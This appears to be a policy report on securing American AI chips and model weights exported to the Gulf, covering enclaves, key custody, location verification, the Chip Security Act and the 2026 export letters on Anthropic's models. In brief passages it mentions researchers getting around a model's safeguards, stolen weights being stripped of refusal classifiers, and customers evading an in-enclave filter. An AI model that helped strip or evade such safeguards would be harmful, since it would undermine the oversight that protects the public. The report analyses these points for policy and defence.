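- To obtain the content of communications, investigators need a warrant. A judge must find probable cause that someone has committed a specific crime and that the account contains evidence of it.
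- If another country's law forbids the disclosure, US courts weigh the interests of both countries.
- A foreign subsidiary's data is within reach if a company under US jurisdiction has enough control over it, which depends on the facts of the case.

A judge can forbid the provider from telling the customer about the order, generally for up to a year.

Foreign governments also worry about US intelligence agencies, which do not depend on the CLOUD Act. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008, lets these agencies collect foreigners' communications from American providers without a separate warrant for each target, and requires the providers to assist.

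Encryption limits what a provider can disclose. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the CLOUD Act gives investigators no new power to make companies decrypt data, though it does not stop companies from helping to decrypt it. If a customer's prompts were readable only inside an enclave, the provider could hand over encrypted data and any records it kept, such as the account holder's name, payments, and the times and volume of use. Investigators who wanted the prompts would have to approach the customer or find another way to obtain them.

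Enclaves can protect a host state's data from US government access only if the provider cannot read that data. If the provider could secretly change the enclave's software and copy the next prompt, the customer would be relying on the provider to refuse a government request to do so, or on a court not to order the change. The CLOUD Act does not settle whether a court could order it.

### What Gulf customers can buy

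The largest example is Abu Dhabi's sovereign cloud, which the emirate's government commissioned from Microsoft and Core42, G42's cloud business. The UAE Government's *AI enabled digital transformation via PPPP* says the system will be able to process more than 11 million digital interactions a day between the government, residents and businesses. It runs on Microsoft's Azure, and G42's chief executive, quoted by the Abu Dhabi Department of Government Enablement, says Core42's own software, Insight, adds the sovereign controls. Egan cites the project as a model of how American computing can meet a partner's wish for sovereignty.

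Core42 lists local data storage, Azure's confidential computing and an external hardware security module among the features. The module is a device that stores encryption keys and uses them internally, so the keys never leave it. Customers manage the keys, but Core42 does not say in the list who runs the device. An executive says in Fast Company Middle East's *How Core42 is powering digital sovereignty in the UAE* that customers want assurance that their data never leaves the country. Local storage can provide that assurance, but who can read the data depends on who controls the keys.

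If a ministry runs the module itself, it can keep the keys from both Microsoft and Core42. If Core42 runs it, the ministry is trusting a local company instead of an American one. But the export rule of July 2026 gives G42 and Core42 until April 2027 to become US companies. If Core42 does, it would clearly be subject to US courts, and leaving the keys with it would offer much less protection from US orders.

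Singal (2026), in *Microsoft expands sovereign cloud offerings as data control concerns grow*, reports that Microsoft has since begun letting customers keep their root keys, which protect all their other keys, in their own hardware or with a third party they trust. Customers can then refuse to let Microsoft use the keys. But any Microsoft service that processes their data outside an enclave still has to decrypt it first.

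Customers can also run the model on their own premises. Google offers its Gemini models on Google Distributed Cloud, which runs on hardware at the customer's site. Microsoft now offers AI that works offline on customers' own machines, according to *Microsoft adds EU access oversight and offline AI to its sovereign cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Enclave42, a startup in Dubai, sells inference inside enclaves built on Intel's TDX and Nvidia's GPUs. Middle East AI News reports that the company offers 13 open-source models, has access to about 100 GPUs and is installing its own GPUs in the UAE. Customers can generate a unique code, download the attestation evidence and check for themselves that the enclave was active. Confidential inference is therefore already on sale in the Gulf, but Enclave42's models are open source, so the service does not also have to protect secret weights.

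The UAE does not appear to rely on these protections for its most secret work. A Core42 executive told TahawulTech that open, sensitive and confidential data can go into the public cloud. Red Hat, which supplies software for Core42's private clouds, says customers can use those clouds for their most critical and classified work.

Saudi Arabia has proposed "data embassies", which would protect foreign companies from the Saudi state. Under a 2025 draft law, operators of foreign computer systems in Saudi Arabia would be subject only to the laws of their home countries, according to Computer Weekly's *Data embassies and US embargo halt give Saudi AI hope*. Bahrain has had a similar law since 2018, and the UAE has made agreements with France and Italy.

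A data embassy could give an American developer a legal right to keep Saudi officials away from its model weights, and an enclave would make that right harder to violate. But a property adviser in Dubai asked Computer Weekly who decides the law in Saudi Arabia, since a government that grants such a right can also withdraw it. An American data embassy could be a poor place for a Saudi ministry to store secrets, because US law would apply to the machines even though they were in Saudi Arabia.

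### One server with two secrets

Suppose a ministry in Abu Dhabi wants to use a model from a developer in California, on a server run by a local company. The developer wants to hide the weights from the ministry and the local operator. The ministry wants to hide its prompts from the developer and the operator. A single enclave could do both:

1. The developer and the ministry each build the loader and confirm that their copies match. The developer checks that the loader cannot output the weights, and the ministry checks that it cannot keep prompts or send them to anyone else.
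2. The enclave sends an attestation report to the developer's key service and receives the weights key, as it would if only the weights were secret.
3. The ministry's computer checks a report from the same enclave. The two agree on a session key, and the ministry uses it to encrypt its prompts.
4. The enclave decrypts the weights and the prompts, runs the model, and encrypts the answers with the session key.

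Each side also sends a random number for the enclave to include in its report, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.

| Key | Who holds it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Weights key | The developer and the enclave | Hides the weights from the ministry and the operator |
| Session key | The ministry and the enclave | Hides prompts and answers from the developer and the operator |
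| Memory key | The CPU | Hides the contents of the server's main memory from everyone outside the enclave |
| Attestation keys | The CPU and GPUs, whose makers vouch for them | Prove to both sides that the enclave is genuine |

The developer and the ministry have to trust the same chips because inference requires the weights and the prompts to be readable in the same place. On a server with an Intel processor and Nvidia GPUs, both depend on Intel and Nvidia. Someone who could forge the attestation might obtain the key to the weights from the developer and the prompts from the ministry.

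They also have to agree on every software update. Suppose the developer finds a flaw in the loader and stops sending keys to the old version, but the ministry needs five days to review the new one. Any server that restarts during the review cannot serve the ministry, because the developer rejects the old loader and the ministry has not yet accepted the new one. The two sides could agree to keep using the old version until the review ends, but both would be exposed to the flaw.

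### How much can the ministry rely on this?

France's official guidance relies on the choice of provider, rather than on confidential computing, to protect data from US legal orders. ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the country's cybersecurity agency, calls the technology a useful extra layer of defense but advises customers not to rely on it against a hostile cloud provider. It concludes that confidential computing alone does not meet the requirements on foreign laws in SecNumCloud, France's security standard for cloud services. *Cloud*, from the French data protection authority CNIL, recommends that the most sensitive data go to a provider subject only to European law.

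One of ANSSI's reasons is that customers can check less than they may think. On the cloud services it examined, the provider supplied some of the first software to run inside a confidential virtual machine, and customers could not fully inspect it. Some providers also sell "confidential services" that they run themselves and share among customers, and ANSSI says a customer can never meaningfully verify these. A ministry would need to know whether it was checking the whole program that handled its prompts or only the virtual machine around it.

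ANSSI's alternatives are either a provider the customer trusts or dedicated hardware in a building with controlled access. The second option would suit an Emirati ministry, but it would give the UAE government the physical access that the model's developer fears.

Physical attacks such as TEE.fail are a smaller danger to the ministry than to the developer, because an American agency would have to get equipment into a building in Abu Dhabi where local guards control the doors. The ministry has more reason to worry about the chip makers. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American, and whoever controls their signing keys could vouch for a false enclave. ANSSI notes that confidential computing does not protect against the manufacturer or against attackers with "a very high power to coerce suppliers". No public evidence shows that US agencies have made a chip maker do this, but the ministry cannot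 rule it out by checking an attestation report.

In 2026 Core42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research center in Abu Dhabi, agreed to work on locally developed security and sovereignty technology, according to Telecompaper's *Core42 and TII partner on sovereign cloud and AI security* (2026). Local software could reduce the UAE's dependence on American key management, but it would not replace the signing keys built into American chips.

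### Privacy without independence

Better privacy can't resolve host states' fear of a remote shutdown, because a ministry can keep its prompts secret and still lose the service. The developer can refuse to send the weights key, the cloud company can close the account, and the chip maker can revoke certificates or stop issuing security updates. With a 24-hour lease, the servers would stop within a day. IFP wants American companies to keep the power to revoke access, and it values American-run cloud services partly because they create "long-term dependence on American infrastructure".

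| Arrangement | Can the American provider read the prompts? | Can it stop the service? | What protects secret weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary American cloud in the Gulf | Usually | Yes | The provider's own security |
| Enclave, with the weights key in the United States and the session key at the ministry | Not if the enclave works | Yes | The enclave and control of the key |
| American model running offline at the ministry | No, if the software is sound | Not at once, but it can end updates | The enclave alone, if there is one |
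| Open model run by a local company | No | No, though chip makers can still end updates | Nothing to protect |

Running a closed American model offline gives the ministry the most independence it can have with such a model. It also removes the daily check from the United States, so the developer could not withdraw permission after a seizure. Holding the keys in the United States shifts control from the ministry to the developer.

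### Privacy against monitoring

Strong privacy for customers conflicts with export conditions that require monitoring of use. The conflict appears in *Silicon Statecraft* (2025), a War on the Rocks essay by a former US Army special operations soldier. It goes further than the CNAS and IFP proposals by making enclaves for frontier weights a standard term of Gulf deals. It also proposes access logs that US auditors can review and live reports from the chips of when their work crosses "red lines". If the enclave hides the work from everyone outside, those reports cannot show what a customer asked the model to do.

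Without reading prompts, providers could still see who the customer is, how many chips it uses, when it uses them and how much data goes in and out. That is probably enough to apply the November 2026 rule on renting computing power to Chinese companies. It might also reveal that a customer was distilling the model. It would not show whether an approved customer was designing a weapon.

Putting a filter inside the enclave could preserve some control over what customers ask. The filter would refuse dangerous requests and send the developer only a daily count of refusals. The ministry could inspect the filter's code before approving it. But the developer could not read a refused request to check whether the filter had made a mistake, and a customer who learned to evade the filter would leave no readable record.

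The War on the Rocks essay also proposes human rights audits, because Gulf governments might use AI for mass surveillance or repression. Strong privacy would hide a police agency's prompts from the auditors too. Washington could demand readable logs from private companies and offer full privacy only to government ministries, but military and police agencies are among the customers American officials would most want to check.

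## Why do chip makers and host states resist hardware controls mandated by Washington?

Chip makers mainly object to laws that would make them track exported chips or add a way to switch them off, while host states mainly object to relying on decisions made in Washington. Neither group appears to have objected publicly to enclaves themselves, which Nvidia sells and Gulf cloud companies already offer.

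### Three controls with different problems

Confidential computing, location verification and remote disabling raise different objections, but opponents often treat them as one thing. Only remote disabling lets someone elsewhere stop a chip from working. Opponents group the three partly because all of them can use the same component, a secret key that proves the chip's identity to a remote server. A manufacturer that builds in this key for attestation could also use it to check the chip's location, or to make the chip wait for permission before it starts. A data center's owner might reasonably worry that accepting one control would make the others easier to add.

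| Control | Who gains power over the data center? | Objections that apply | Nvidia's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | Whoever holds the keys to the model or data | Some loss of speed, weak protection against physical attacks, and reliance on a foreign key service if the keys are abroad | Sells it |
| Location verification | Whoever receives the location reports | Surveillance, loss of customers' trust, and doubts about whether it works | Offers it as software and requires it for some foreign customers |
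| Remote disabling | Whoever can send the shutdown command | A new target for hackers, and foreign control over vital services | Rejects it |

The Gulf scheme combines confidential computing with a limited form of remote disabling. If a developer in California holds the keys and permission expires every day, the developer can stop its own model in Abu Dhabi, though the chips there can still run other models. A host state could therefore welcome enclaves and still object to keeping the keys in the United States.

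### Nvidia's case against kill switches

In the summer of 2025, members of Congress wanted Nvidia's chips to report their location. PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor* reports that China's Cyberspace Administration summoned the company that summer to explain whether its H20 chip, designed for the Chinese market, had a backdoor. The regulators were worried about possible "tracking and positioning" functions. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that Nvidia replied about a week later with a blog post in English and Chinese.

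Nvidia's post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* denies that the company's chips contain any of the three and argues that they never should, because a built-in off switch would create a single weak point that hackers or hostile governments could exploit. The damage could spread widely, because hospitals, air traffic controllers and city traffic systems all use Nvidia's GPUs.

Nvidia cites the Clipper Chip as a historical example. This 1993 US government design encrypted communications but let the authorities obtain the keys. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and the government backdoor made users distrust the whole system. Nvidia also rejects the comparison with a phone that its owner can find or erase remotely, because the phone's owner chooses to use that software. A kill switch in a GPU would be permanent and outside the owner's control.

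The post does not mention confidential computing, and its arguments apply only partly to the Gulf scheme. The Clipper Chip exposed users' conversations to the government, whereas a developer's key service would hold the keys to the developer's model. A ministry using that model could encrypt its prompts with a separate key. Nvidia's warning about a single weak point is more relevant, because someone who broke into the key service might obtain the keys to every foreign copy of the model or shut down all the sites that depended on the service.

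Nvidia accepts software controls that operate "with the user's knowledge and consent". A daily permission would probably meet that standard if a Gulf customer had agreed to it in a contract. The customer's consent would be less clear if Washington had made the same term a condition of every sale.

Chip makers would have more reason to resist if a rule required enclaves that withstand physical attack, as RAND recommends, because they would have to design new processors to comply. A rule that accepted current products would cost them far less, but it would leave the enclaves open to physical attack, which is the Gulf scheme's main weakness.

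### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act, the main bill on location verification, is aimed at smuggling. Members of both houses of Congress introduced it in May 2025. The June 2026 version posted by the House Rules Committee (2026) gives the Commerce Department a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that companies export or move within a foreign country. The mechanism must provide a reliable way to verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern.

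That wording leaves room for several methods. In the original text, *Chip Security Act* (2025), from Rep. Huizenga's office, the mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. A draft substitute, also posted by the House Rules Committee, gave examples:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic certification by an American company that it still has secure control of all the chips
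- location checks that use pings, which are short messages that a chip has to answer

The time a chip takes to answer a ping limits how far away it can be. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers in a millisecond and has to go there and back, so a chip that answers a server in Abu Dhabi within 5 milliseconds is at most about 500 kilometers away. If smugglers had moved it to Shanghai, about 6,400 kilometers away, the reply would take at least 64 milliseconds. The chip has to sign its reply with its own secret key, since otherwise a computer in Abu Dhabi could answer for it. A smuggler who extracted that key could still defeat the check.

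None of these methods would protect model weights, and the bill does not appear to require remote disabling. But AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), which summarizes an earlier version of the bill, lists a duty to report tampering and a requirement to assess and develop further security mechanisms. Opponents could see that assessment as a route to stricter controls, while supporters of enclaves could use it to get the government to study enclaves.

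### How the industry responded

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026. It objected to mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" and warned that they could reduce global trust in American chips (SIA 2026). This objection is weaker against a version of the bill that accepts audits, since companies already count equipment. It is also weaker against a requirement to use GPU enclaves, which have been on general sale since 2024, but it would apply to the tamper-resistant enclosures that researchers have proposed.

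CCIA and other industry groups jointly asked lawmakers to evaluate the technology with NIST and chip engineers before writing any requirement into law. Their request could lead to a better rule or simply delay one. Jang also wanted Commerce to support technical standards for enclaves.

*The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, an article in DQIndia, accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify where chips are. But it argues that a government mandate would suggest that Washington was taking more control of American AI technology, and would make foreign buyers doubt the technology's security and privacy. The same argument could apply to compulsory enclaves. An Emirati ministry might distrust an enclave the US government had insisted on, even if it would have trusted the same enclave had it chosen it freely.

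Six companies, however, wrote to congressional leaders in support of the bill, according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. They expected verification to bring faster export approvals, larger deals and access to new markets. The original bill includes a similar claim, that better detection of smuggling could let more partner countries receive larger shipments with less paperwork. This is the most attractive form of the deal for a Gulf buyer, but it offers little to G42 while the company can import chips without a license.

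Nvidia may also be more confident about the technology than its trade association. Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could do what the bill required. According to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), Foster said the company never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions. Foster is therefore the only source for the claim, though Nvidia's later actions make it more plausible.

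### From voluntary software to a condition of sale

Nvidia announced monitoring software called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) describes it as a tool that lets customers track their chips' performance across data centers. At that stage, the software was consistent with the position in Nvidia's post because customers would use it for their own benefit.

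On November 30, 2026, three days before its chief executive was due to testify in the Senate, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that the software will verify the identity and location of Nvidia's products for audits by BIS.

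Nvidia has therefore adopted by contract something close to the tracking that its trade association opposed as a law. This is consistent with Nvidia's objection to kill switches, because a location report cannot turn a chip off, but it undermines the claim that verification is infeasible. It also shows that a supplier can impose a security term on foreign customers without a US rule. An AI developer could likewise require enclaves.

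The requirement might reach Core42, which rents out computing power in the UAE. If it does, Washington would regain some of the visibility it gave up there in July 2026. The effect could be temporary, because the requirement covers only foreign companies and Core42 is supposed to become a US company.

### Huang's testimony on smuggling

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026 that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of having sworn earlier that there was no evidence of smuggling. According to the transcript in *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026), Huang explained that Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which sell finished machines to data centers and cloud companies. Chips can be diverted at any point in this chain.

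In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said Fleet Intelligence would help detect smuggling but that no company could stop it alone. He believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them to China. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

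Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company. Warren said that Huang had claimed to have counted all its chips, and that some had since reportedly turned up in Shanghai. Huang said Nvidia was still investigating. If the reports are right, they illustrate the weakness of occasional audits, since even a correct count does not show where the chips will be a month later. Continuous location checks would be better at detecting chips moved between audits.

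Huang also said that not all customers or countries would necessarily accept Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's location software. The remark suggests that Nvidia expects some resistance even to a control that cannot shut anything down. It is not evidence that Gulf governments would refuse enclaves, because Huang was discussing a different technology and has a commercial interest in the matter.

### The bill's status in December 2026

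The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). The Congressional Budget Office expected the act to require about $12 million in federal spending through 2031 (*H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act*, 2026). That is a small amount for the government, but it excludes what chip makers and data centers would spend to comply.

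On the day of Huang's hearing, Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for the chip bills for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to add the Chip Security Act and two other bills to the annual defense bill and needed only his approval.

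The Chip Security Act was not yet law on December 4, and its final wording could still change. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act's chances of passing as part of this year's bill are good. But last year Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied to have a different chip measure removed from the bill.

In a March 2026 letter, the office of Sen. Cotton, a sponsor of location checks, called for them while conceding that "no tool is foolproof". Officials would need to be as frank about the limits of enclaves, because if they promised complete protection, the rule would lose credibility after the next successful attack.

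### What Gulf governments and companies want

No Gulf government or company appears to have publicly opposed enclaves or keeping decryption keys in the United States. This doesn't mean they would accept a requirement, because Washington has not publicly asked them to. Their likely objections to the Gulf scheme have to be inferred from their known complaints and interests, which concern conditions in general.

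Sovereignty is the clearest concern. Enclaves fit well with the local storage and customer-managed keys that Core42 sells, but a key service in California does not, because it exposes the customer to a remote shutdown.

IFP finds this worry in many countries. It says most of them want American technology without becoming dependent on the United States, and may see offers of long-term partnership as coercive. It names Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria as countries with strong reasons to keep their options open between Washington and Beijing. The Gulf states may be less worried because they have more money and closer military ties with the United States, but they would have more to lose if large data centers stopped running.

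The fear of dependence is reasonable, and President Trump's sudden threat to tax foreign data centers shows how quickly the terms can change. A host state might accept a foreign key service more readily if a contract limited the reasons for refusing a key, required notice before any shutdown except in an emergency, and let permission last several days. Each term would also give a hostile host more time to use a stolen or seized machine.

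Delay is a more practical complaint. IFP says American officials spent a year on intensive talks about AI with the UAE before the announcements of May 2025. G42 and Humain then waited six months for their first large approvals. If chips with a useful life of three to five years sat idle at a finished site for six months while officials approved its enclaves, they would lose between a tenth and a sixth of that life. The loss would be much smaller if the operator knew the requirements before ordering the hardware.

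Host states also care about equal treatment. The Diffusion Rule gave 18 allies better terms than the UAE and Saudi Arabia. When Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule, it complained that the rule had downgraded dozens of countries to second-tier status. An enclave requirement for the Gulf alone would invite the same complaint. Washington could avoid this by requiring enclaves wherever an American company stores a frontier model abroad, including in Britain and Australia. That would also make technical sense, since a thief needs only one badly protected copy, but it would give more governments a reason to object.

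Gulf buyers have accepted demanding terms before, including G42's reported promise to remove Chinese equipment and the license conditions on KAUST's supercomputer. They seem willing to give up some control in exchange for benefits such as chips or investment.

### Would strict terms push buyers to China?

Opponents of strict export terms often argue that buyers who dislike them will turn to China. For large data centers, this is unlikely in the short run because China makes too few chips. Based on figures IFP cites for 2025, American companies made 14 to 55 times as many AI data center chips as Chinese companies did. The gap in computing power is even larger because Chinese chips are generally slower.

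The UAE deal reportedly allowed 500,000 advanced chips a year. That would be less than 5% of American output, but 62% of the highest estimate of Chinese output and two and a half times the lowest. China would have to deny new chips to most of its own AI companies to supply the UAE with that many.

These figures are now a year old, and Chinese production has probably grown. But even if Chinese output had tripled from the highest estimate while American output stayed flat, American companies would still make more than four times as many chips. Events in late 2026 also suggest that China remains short of chips. Chinese buyers are still obtaining smuggled Nvidia chips, and American officials thought Chinese companies were renting enough computing power abroad to justify a new rule in November. Warren told the Senate, without specifying the period, that Nvidia had sold nearly a million advanced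 chips to China, more than the highest estimate of China's own output in 2025.

New American restrictions could tighten China's chip supply further. According to Faisal, one bill that may be added to the defense bill would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and another would limit China's access to the machines that make advanced chips. Chinese companies would then need more of the chips China makes, leaving fewer to export. But the restrictions would also give China a stronger reason to expand production, so the argument could become more persuasive in the 2030s.

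A requirement to use enclaves is more likely to drive buyers away from American AI models than from American chips, because switching models is much easier than replacing 100,000 chips. The requirement would apply to closed American models, and a buyer who disliked it could run an open model on the same Nvidia hardware. Several of the leading open models, such as DeepSeek and Qwen, are Chinese. The buyer would not need permission from an American developer, but would give up whatever advantage the best American models had at the time.

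American companies would probably lose few customers if enclaves slowed a model by 3%. They could lose more, especially ministries and public services, if the controls let Washington stop the model. A developer might keep those customers by offering them an older model without expiring keys and applying the stricter terms only to its most capable model.

The UAE's experience does not support the claim that strict terms drive buyers away. G42 stayed with American suppliers through more than two years of license requirements, slow approvals and pressure to cut its Chinese ties. When BIS lifted the license requirement for G42 and others in July 2026, it did not cite the risk that the UAE would buy Chinese chips instead as a reason.

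That decision has nevertheless made hardware controls easier to resist. The UAE obtained better access without any visible new commitment on security, so G42 has little reason to accept enclaves in exchange for chips it can already buy. Saudi Arabia still needs licenses, but it can point to the UAE and ask why it should accept more conditions.

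## How could the United States impose and check such a condition now?

The most direct route is for the Commerce Department to require American developers to get a license before storing a frontier model's weights abroad, and to grant licenses only for sites with enclaves. In June 2026 Commerce required licenses for two of Anthropic's models for 18 days, though it was concerned with who could use the models rather than with theft of the weights. Chip licenses no longer cover the main sites in Abu Dhabi. Whichever route Washington chose, it would still lack a standard for testing the enclaves.

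| Route | Who it reaches now | Main obstacle to an enclave condition |
|---|---|---|
| Chip licenses | Humain and other Saudi buyers, MGX, and UAE companies not on the approved list | Saudi Arabia may get the UAE's treatment |
| The UAE's approved list | G42, Core42, UAE government agencies and eight American companies | BIS would have to amend the rule or use the April 2027 deadline |
| VEU approval | No data centers | BIS removed the program for data centers in November 2026 |
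| Licenses for models | Any developer that Commerce notifies, wherever it sends the model | Disputed legal basis |
| American AI Exports Program | Groups of companies that apply for support | Voluntary |
| New legislation | Whoever Congress names | The main pending bills concern chips, not weights |
| Developers' contracts | Every foreign site that hosts the developer's model | The developer can waive its own terms |

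### Conditions on chips

A condition on a chip license would bind the buyer of the chips, who may not own the models that run on them. Commerce could, for example, require that Humain's new chips hold an American company's unpublished weights only inside an enclave. The condition would cover every developer that rented those machines.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could publish such terms in advance. It published export conditions for China in January 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips with case-by-case review, but only for chips that meet stated conditions, including that they are on sale in the United States. A similar notice for Saudi Arabia could list enclaves among its conditions, so that Humain would know the requirement before ordering hardware.

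This route may not remain available. Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule of July 2026 to become the template for other partners. It also reports that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that month that the administration no longer intended to replace the Diffusion Rule. Officials would therefore need another rule to apply a requirement to all countries.

The best opportunity to impose the condition in the UAE comes on April 6, 2027, when the approval of G42 and Core42 expires unless they have become US companies or BIS extends it. Morgan Lewis notes that the rule does not define "become US companies". BIS therefore has room to bargain and could ask for enclaves before it accepts the companies' new status or extends their approval.

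The approval of the eight American companies has no expiry date, so BIS would have to amend the rule to add conditions for them. It could do so quickly. According to the Federal Register notice, export control law exempted the July rule from the usual public comment period and delay before taking effect. The same exemption would presumably cover a rule that added a security standard or removed a company from the list.

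VEU approval would have suited an enclave requirement because BIS could have set one standard for a site and then allowed many shipments to it. That program is gone, so BIS would have to write a new one. Adding a security standard to the UAE's approved list would be simpler.

### The letters of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for general use. Mythos has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

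On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a license for certain exports. The letter barred Anthropic from giving either model to foreign nationals anywhere without a license and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), which carried a Bloomberg report. The ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's staff. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

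A second letter, on June 26, let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 without a license to organizations named in an annex. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Commerce had evaluated the risk of diversion and that Lutnick considered the safeguards appropriate. The letter also recorded that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols and standards. The exemption covered foreign employees of the named organizations and of Anthropic, but Fable 5 still required a license, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

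Neither letter applies today. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick announced on June 30 that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn" and that neither model needed a license any longer. Fable returned to users worldwide the next day.

The episode showed how quickly Commerce can act. Kessler told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the June 12 letter beforehand and that none had to, according to S&P Global (2026). The government can also get results without a formal order. It asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

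### Could a license for a model require enclaves?

The United States could probably impose such a condition through BIS, which can attach conditions to the licenses it grants. The June 12 letter covered both sending the models abroad and letting foreigners use them. A future letter could require a developer to get a license before storing a model's weights in the UAE, and the license could specify the site, the approved hardware and the location of the key service.

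The letter cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown sets out. The Export Control Reform Act lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The export regulations also let BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to require a license for every foreign person.

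Critics mainly dispute whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated remote access to cloud software as outside the export rules. Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the directive. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, so the court may never rule on the question.

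That dispute matters less for weights stored in Abu Dhabi, because a developer has to send the file there. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that BIS has traditionally looked for the transfer of the technology itself, such as source code. A user who only prompts a model never receives its weights, but the essay concludes that access to the weights themselves probably counts as a release of technology.

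Some legal uncertainty would remain. Under the export regulations, "technology" means information required to develop, produce or use an item, and Mayer Brown notes that the June letter did not say which controlled items the models were required for. There has also been no export category for model weights since November. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use 0Y521, a holding category for newly controlled items, and publish the technical thresholds at which a model becomes subject to export controls.

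A public category would be better than a series of letters. A letter binds only the company that receives it, so one developer might have to use enclaves in the Gulf while a competitor did not. Letters are also confidential unless someone leaks them, as happened in June. Neither method would probably cover models whose weights anyone can download, because the regulations exempt software that is already widely available.

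The government's concern in June would apply even more strongly to stolen weights. A thief could run Fable without its classifiers, the smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests, and try to train away the model's own refusals.

### Financing, legislation and contracts

The American AI Exports Program could make enclaves a condition of federal financing. The program's first call for proposals ran from April 1 to June 30, 2026, according to Alvarez & Marsal, so a new requirement would have to go into the agreements with the chosen groups or into a later call. A lender could stop payments if a site failed an inspection, which would be an effective penalty while the site was under construction. This route matters more in countries that need the money than in the Gulf.

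Congress could settle the legal questions by defining model weights and requiring a license to store them abroad. The Chip Security Act would not do this, but Alvarez & Marsal says its sponsor has described a future system in which controlled chips need a cryptographic license that expires and can be renewed or revoked. That system resembles the expiring keys of the Gulf scheme, but it would control the whole chip instead of one developer's model. It also goes well beyond the bill's current text, and Nvidia would probably see it as a kill switch.

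AI companies could act soonest. A developer can require enclaves in its hosting contracts and withhold the decryption key from any site that does not comply, whether in Abu Dhabi, London or Texas. But the developer might relax its terms to win a large contract.

An agreement among developers would reduce that risk. When Commerce lifted the controls in June, Anthropic promised to work with the government and other companies on a shared, voluntary security standard. It also promised to give officials early access to models and tell them about serious ways around the safeguards. These promises mainly concern misuse by customers, but the standard could also cover how developers protect weights abroad.

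### Checking compliance: Shaheen III

Export controls depend on someone being able to verify how a buyer uses the chips after the sale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls themselves provide no way to do this. Officials have to add the checks through license conditions.

The United States approved 35,000 chips each for G42 and Humain in 2025. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* mentions security and reporting requirements for these chips but does not describe them. Middle East AI News' *US approves up to 70,000 advanced AI chips for G42, HUMAIN* adds only that BIS was working with both companies on compliance monitoring.

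More is known about Shaheen III, the supercomputer at the Saudi university KAUST. It has 2,800 of Nvidia's GH200 chips, each of which combines a CPU and a GPU. KAUST's *Top-ranked Arab university unveils Middle East's most powerful supercomputer* says that HPE, which built the supercomputer, transferred ownership of the chips in October 2025 in full compliance with BIS's license conditions. KAUST planned to open the new section containing these chips to researchers in early 2026.

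The "GPU partition" mentioned in descriptions of the project is the section of the supercomputer that contains the GPUs, not a sealed area for sensitive models. An older section uses only CPUs and has its own rules. KAUST's *High-Performance Computing Systems Procedures for Terms and Conditions of Usage* (2024) says that the CPU section is subject to US export controls, and lists countries by the tiers those controls use for computers.

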